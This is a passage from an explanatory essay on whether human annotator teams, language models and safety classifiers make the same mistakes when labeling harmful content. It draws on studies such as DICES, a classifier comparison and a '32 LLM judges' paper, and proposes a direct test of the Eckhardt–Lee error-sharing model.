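The paper doesn't report normalized scores for the regions. They would be roughly 0.84 to 0.95 if agreement among "everyone else" is close to the 0.11 that men and women show across the whole dataset. On that assumption, each region's vote shares would be strongly correlated with the rest of the world's. As with Goyal's groups, there are no expert labels to check whether the regions also make the same mistakes.

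Aroyo and colleagues recruited 93 annotators in India and 80 in the United States for DICES-990, the larger companion to DICES-350, but their paper concentrates on DICES-350 and gives no figure for agreement between the two countries. In *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data*, a related study of chatbot conversations, Aroyo, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2023) found significant differences between annotators from different regions and annotation platforms. Those differences could arise solely because some groups label more strictly than others. The DICES-990 votes are public, so anyone can calculate the item-level correlation between India and the United States.

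### Language models as a second team

When a developer has a language model check human labels, the model is in effect the second team. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) tested whether the texts that are hard for people to label are also hard for models. They took 14 yes-or-no classification tasks from published political science studies and drew 100 texts for each. The three researchers, all doctoral students, and 13 models labeled the texts under identical written instructions, and the students didn't discuss difficult cases.

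None of the 14 tasks concerns harm. They include judging whether a text is about taxes, gun control or the enforcement of a smoking ban. The closest to a harm label is probably negative campaigning, which the students found the easiest task.

The researchers set aside one student at a time and counted a text as clear if the other two agreed and ambiguous if they didn't. They measured how often the models matched the student they had set aside. In the seven tasks where the students were more consistent, the match rate averaged about 0.89 on clear texts and 0.66 on ambiguous ones. In the other seven, the averages were about 0.81 and 0.65.

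A model that never made a mistake would show a similar fall in agreement on the ambiguous texts, so the fall doesn't show that the models found those texts hard. If people mislabeled four-fifths of the texts 2 percent of the time and the rest 35 percent of the time, a perfect model would match the third person on 94 percent of clear texts and 73 percent of ambiguous ones. The gap would come entirely from the third person, who is also more likely to be wrong about an ambiguous text.

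Disagreement among the models is better evidence because it is calculated without the students' labels. Nakamura and colleagues measured it with the same formula as the disagreement rate, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models answering yes. In the more consistent tasks, it averaged 0.075 on texts where all three students agreed and 0.250 where they split. In the other tasks, the averages were 0.085 and 0.239. The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers, whose disagreement on the same measure was about 10 percentage points higher on the texts that had divided the students. Students, models and crowd workers therefore found many of the same texts hard.

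Some of that difficulty came from the instructions. For one task, rewriting them with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases raised the students' Krippendorff's alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models improved too, but two small older ones got worse. Berlin and Swanda's smallest model had similar trouble with long definitions of harm.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence when people and models differ. That seems right, but it also means that neither can serve as the reference label for the other. Their study has no independent correct answers, so it shows shared difficulty but not how often students and models were wrong together. The results might also differ for harm labels, since developers train models specifically on how to respond to harmful content.

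### How far models share errors with one another

The disagreement rate between two models only loosely limits how often they are wrong together. Oesterling and colleagues found that models disagreed on 10 to 20 percent of BeaverTails, even within a family, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. If two models disagree on 10 percent of answers and each is wrong on 5 percent, they are never wrong together. If each is wrong on 15 percent, they are wrong together on 10 percent, more than four times the 2.25 percent expected if their errors were independent. BeaverTails comes with human labels, so calculating the models' joint error rate against those labels would take no new annotation. Oesterling and colleagues were studying disagreement and don't report this rate.

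Safety classifiers with different policies can have quite different blind spots. For Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, three widely used classifiers judged the same chatbot answers to harmful questions. Kappa was 0.66 for LlamaGuard and WildGuard, and 0.47 and 0.48 for the pairs that included ShieldGemma. Combined with how often each classifier raised an alarm, these values imply that pairs disagreed on roughly 10 to 16 percent of answers. The overall alarm rates were similar, but the rates for particular harms were not:

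| Answers flagged as unsafe | LlamaGuard | ShieldGemma | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 14% | 17% | 20% |
| Fraud and scams | 15% | 0.2% | 16% |
| Financial crimes | 17% | 0.8% | 23% |
| Cyberattacks | 24% | 4% | 22% |
| Assault | 8% | 26% | 23% |
| Chemical weapons | 16% | 33% | 19% |

ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, but has no policy specifically about fraud. Its errors on fraud therefore have a different source from the other two classifiers' errors, much like those of annotators from a pool with different habits.

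The three classifiers still miss some of the same answers. The researchers labeled an answer unsafe when at least two classifiers flagged it. While reading the results, they found answers that had passed this vote but probably shouldn't have, typically about historical events or nonviolent crimes. At least two classifiers must have missed each of these, though the paper gives no count.

Close agreement between models is just as hard to interpret. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write about 650,000 stories in ten languages and found 1,580 associations between personal characteristics that appeared together unusually often, such as "Jewish" and "high income". The same models and 247 people in the UK then rated, on a five-point scale, whether each association reinforces a harmful stereotype.

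Models disagreed with one another less than people did, but their ratings correlated only moderately (0.62) with the human average. If the models were simply more careful annotators, their ratings should have tracked that average closely, apart from the noise that comes from having only about eight human ratings per association. The differences also followed a pattern. Compared with the UK panel, models underrated the harm in stereotypes about age, religion, immigration status, education and income, and slightly overrated it for gender. After the researchers adjusted for how harsh each model was overall, the pattern was much the same for models from American, European and Chinese developers.

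Models from competing companies depart from the human panel's ratings in the same direction, so they share a bias relative to that panel. The deviations are small, at most about 0.3 points on the scale for any one characteristic. The panel came from one country and was 90 percent White, and Le Jeune and colleagues don't treat its ratings as moral truth. The blind spots might differ with another panel, but that wouldn't change how the models compare with this one. Education and income are also among the characteristics that appear most often in the harmful associations the models produce, so a second model is a weak check on the stereotypes that the first is likely to write.

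### What 32 model judges are worth

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, come closest to measuring shared errors among models on harm data. They selected 1,000 Civil Comments with at least 50 human votes each and had 32 models label every comment as toxic or not. They used the human majority as the reference label and left out ten comments with tied human votes.

They express the overlap as a number of effective votes, meaning the number of judges with independent errors that would be worth as much as the panel. The standard formula for k judges is

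effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. The 32 models were worth 1.68 votes. Solving the formula for ρ gives a correlation of about 0.58. If two such models were each wrong on 20 percent of comments, they would both be wrong on about 13 percent, compared with an independence prediction of 4 percent.

The result also holds outside toxicity. On three language-inference tasks from ChaosNLI, with a different set of 32 models, the panels were worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes.

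Part of the correlation comes from the reference label. If people split 55 to 45 in favor of "toxic" and every model answers "not toxic", all 32 models are counted as wrong, although nearly half the annotators would agree with them. Such cases are common in the sample because Li and colleagues drew equal numbers of comments from five bands of human toxicity votes. Models that are all slightly more lenient than the public would then seem to share many errors. On ordinary comments, most of which are plainly harmless, both the error rate and the correlation could be quite different.

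Li and colleagues also compared the models with the full human vote share, which avoids treating a narrow majority as the truth. The squared error of an estimate from m randomly chosen people falls in proportion to 1/m, so the error of the 32-model panel can be converted into an equivalent number of people. The panel represented the spread of human opinion about as well as 1.5 people would.

Choosing a varied panel helps somewhat. Li and colleagues tried every combination of models for panels of five and seven, and the best panel never consisted of the most accurate individual models. Those strong models largely gave the same answers as one another. Replacing one or two of them with models that ranked 15th or lower made the majority vote 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25 to 56 percent.

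### Testing the Eckhardt–Lee prediction directly

All these studies look at votes after the fact. A direct test of the Eckhardt–Lee model on harm labels would predict how many mistakes two teams will share before looking at their labels:

1. People outside all the groups, such as policy experts, supply a reference label for each item.
2. One group of annotators labels every item, and their errors give an estimate of θ(x). If the group is large, researchers can repeatedly draw two non-overlapping teams of five from it and count how often both majorities are wrong. The average is the model's prediction.
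3. Two other teams, whose votes played no part in the estimate, label the same items separately.
4. The researchers count the items that both teams got wrong, and compare this with the model's prediction and with the product of the two teams' error rates.

No published study appears to have run this test on harm data. The calculation for men and women in DICES-350 approximates only the last step. Li and colleagues measured error correlations within a fixed panel but didn't use them to predict the shared mistakes of new teams.

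If researchers form the two held-out teams by splitting one crowd at random, the prediction will necessarily be right on average, because both teams are random draws from the population that supplied the estimate. This split is useful for testing whether a beta curve fitted to three votes per item can replace a hundred votes per item. To test whether the statistical model describes real labeling projects, researchers need teams with different recruiters, countries or training, or they could use language models as one of the teams.

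The test needs more items when shared mistakes are rarer. On a set as contentious as DICES-350, two teams might both be wrong on 30 percent of conversations. With 350 conversations, the standard error of that rate would be 2.4 percentage points, small enough to rule out an independence prediction near 12 percent. More ordinary content would require many more items. In the earlier invented population, two teams of five were both wrong on 1.6 percent of items, while a beta curve predicted 0.95 percent. Separating those figures by three standard errors would take about 3,400 items.

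The existing datasets each lack something:

| Dataset | Separate groups | Votes per item | Independent reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES-350 | No, one US pool | 104 | Yes, from experts |
| DICES-990 | India and the United States | 60–70 | No, but experts rated the degree of harm in 400 conversations |
| Goyal and colleagues' comments | Three | 5 from each group | Not for the full set |

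DICES-990 probably needs the least work. Experts could add safety labels to its conversations, or researchers could make a first attempt with the 400 harm ratings, counting everything above "benign" as harmful. They could use American votes for the estimate, and the held-out teams could include one from each country. Goyal has far more comments, but five votes from a group would only be enough to predict how often two individual annotators are both wrong. Predicting the shared errors of two five-person teams from so few votes would require assuming a shape for the difficulty function.

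If the held-out teams shared more mistakes than the model predicted, then probably either something misled both teams, such as a bad example in the instructions, or the items were harder for them than for the group that supplied the estimate. Comparing the teams' error rates with that group's would help distinguish these explanations. If the teams shared fewer mistakes than predicted, their blind spots would differ, and a second team would be more useful than one group's disagreement suggests.
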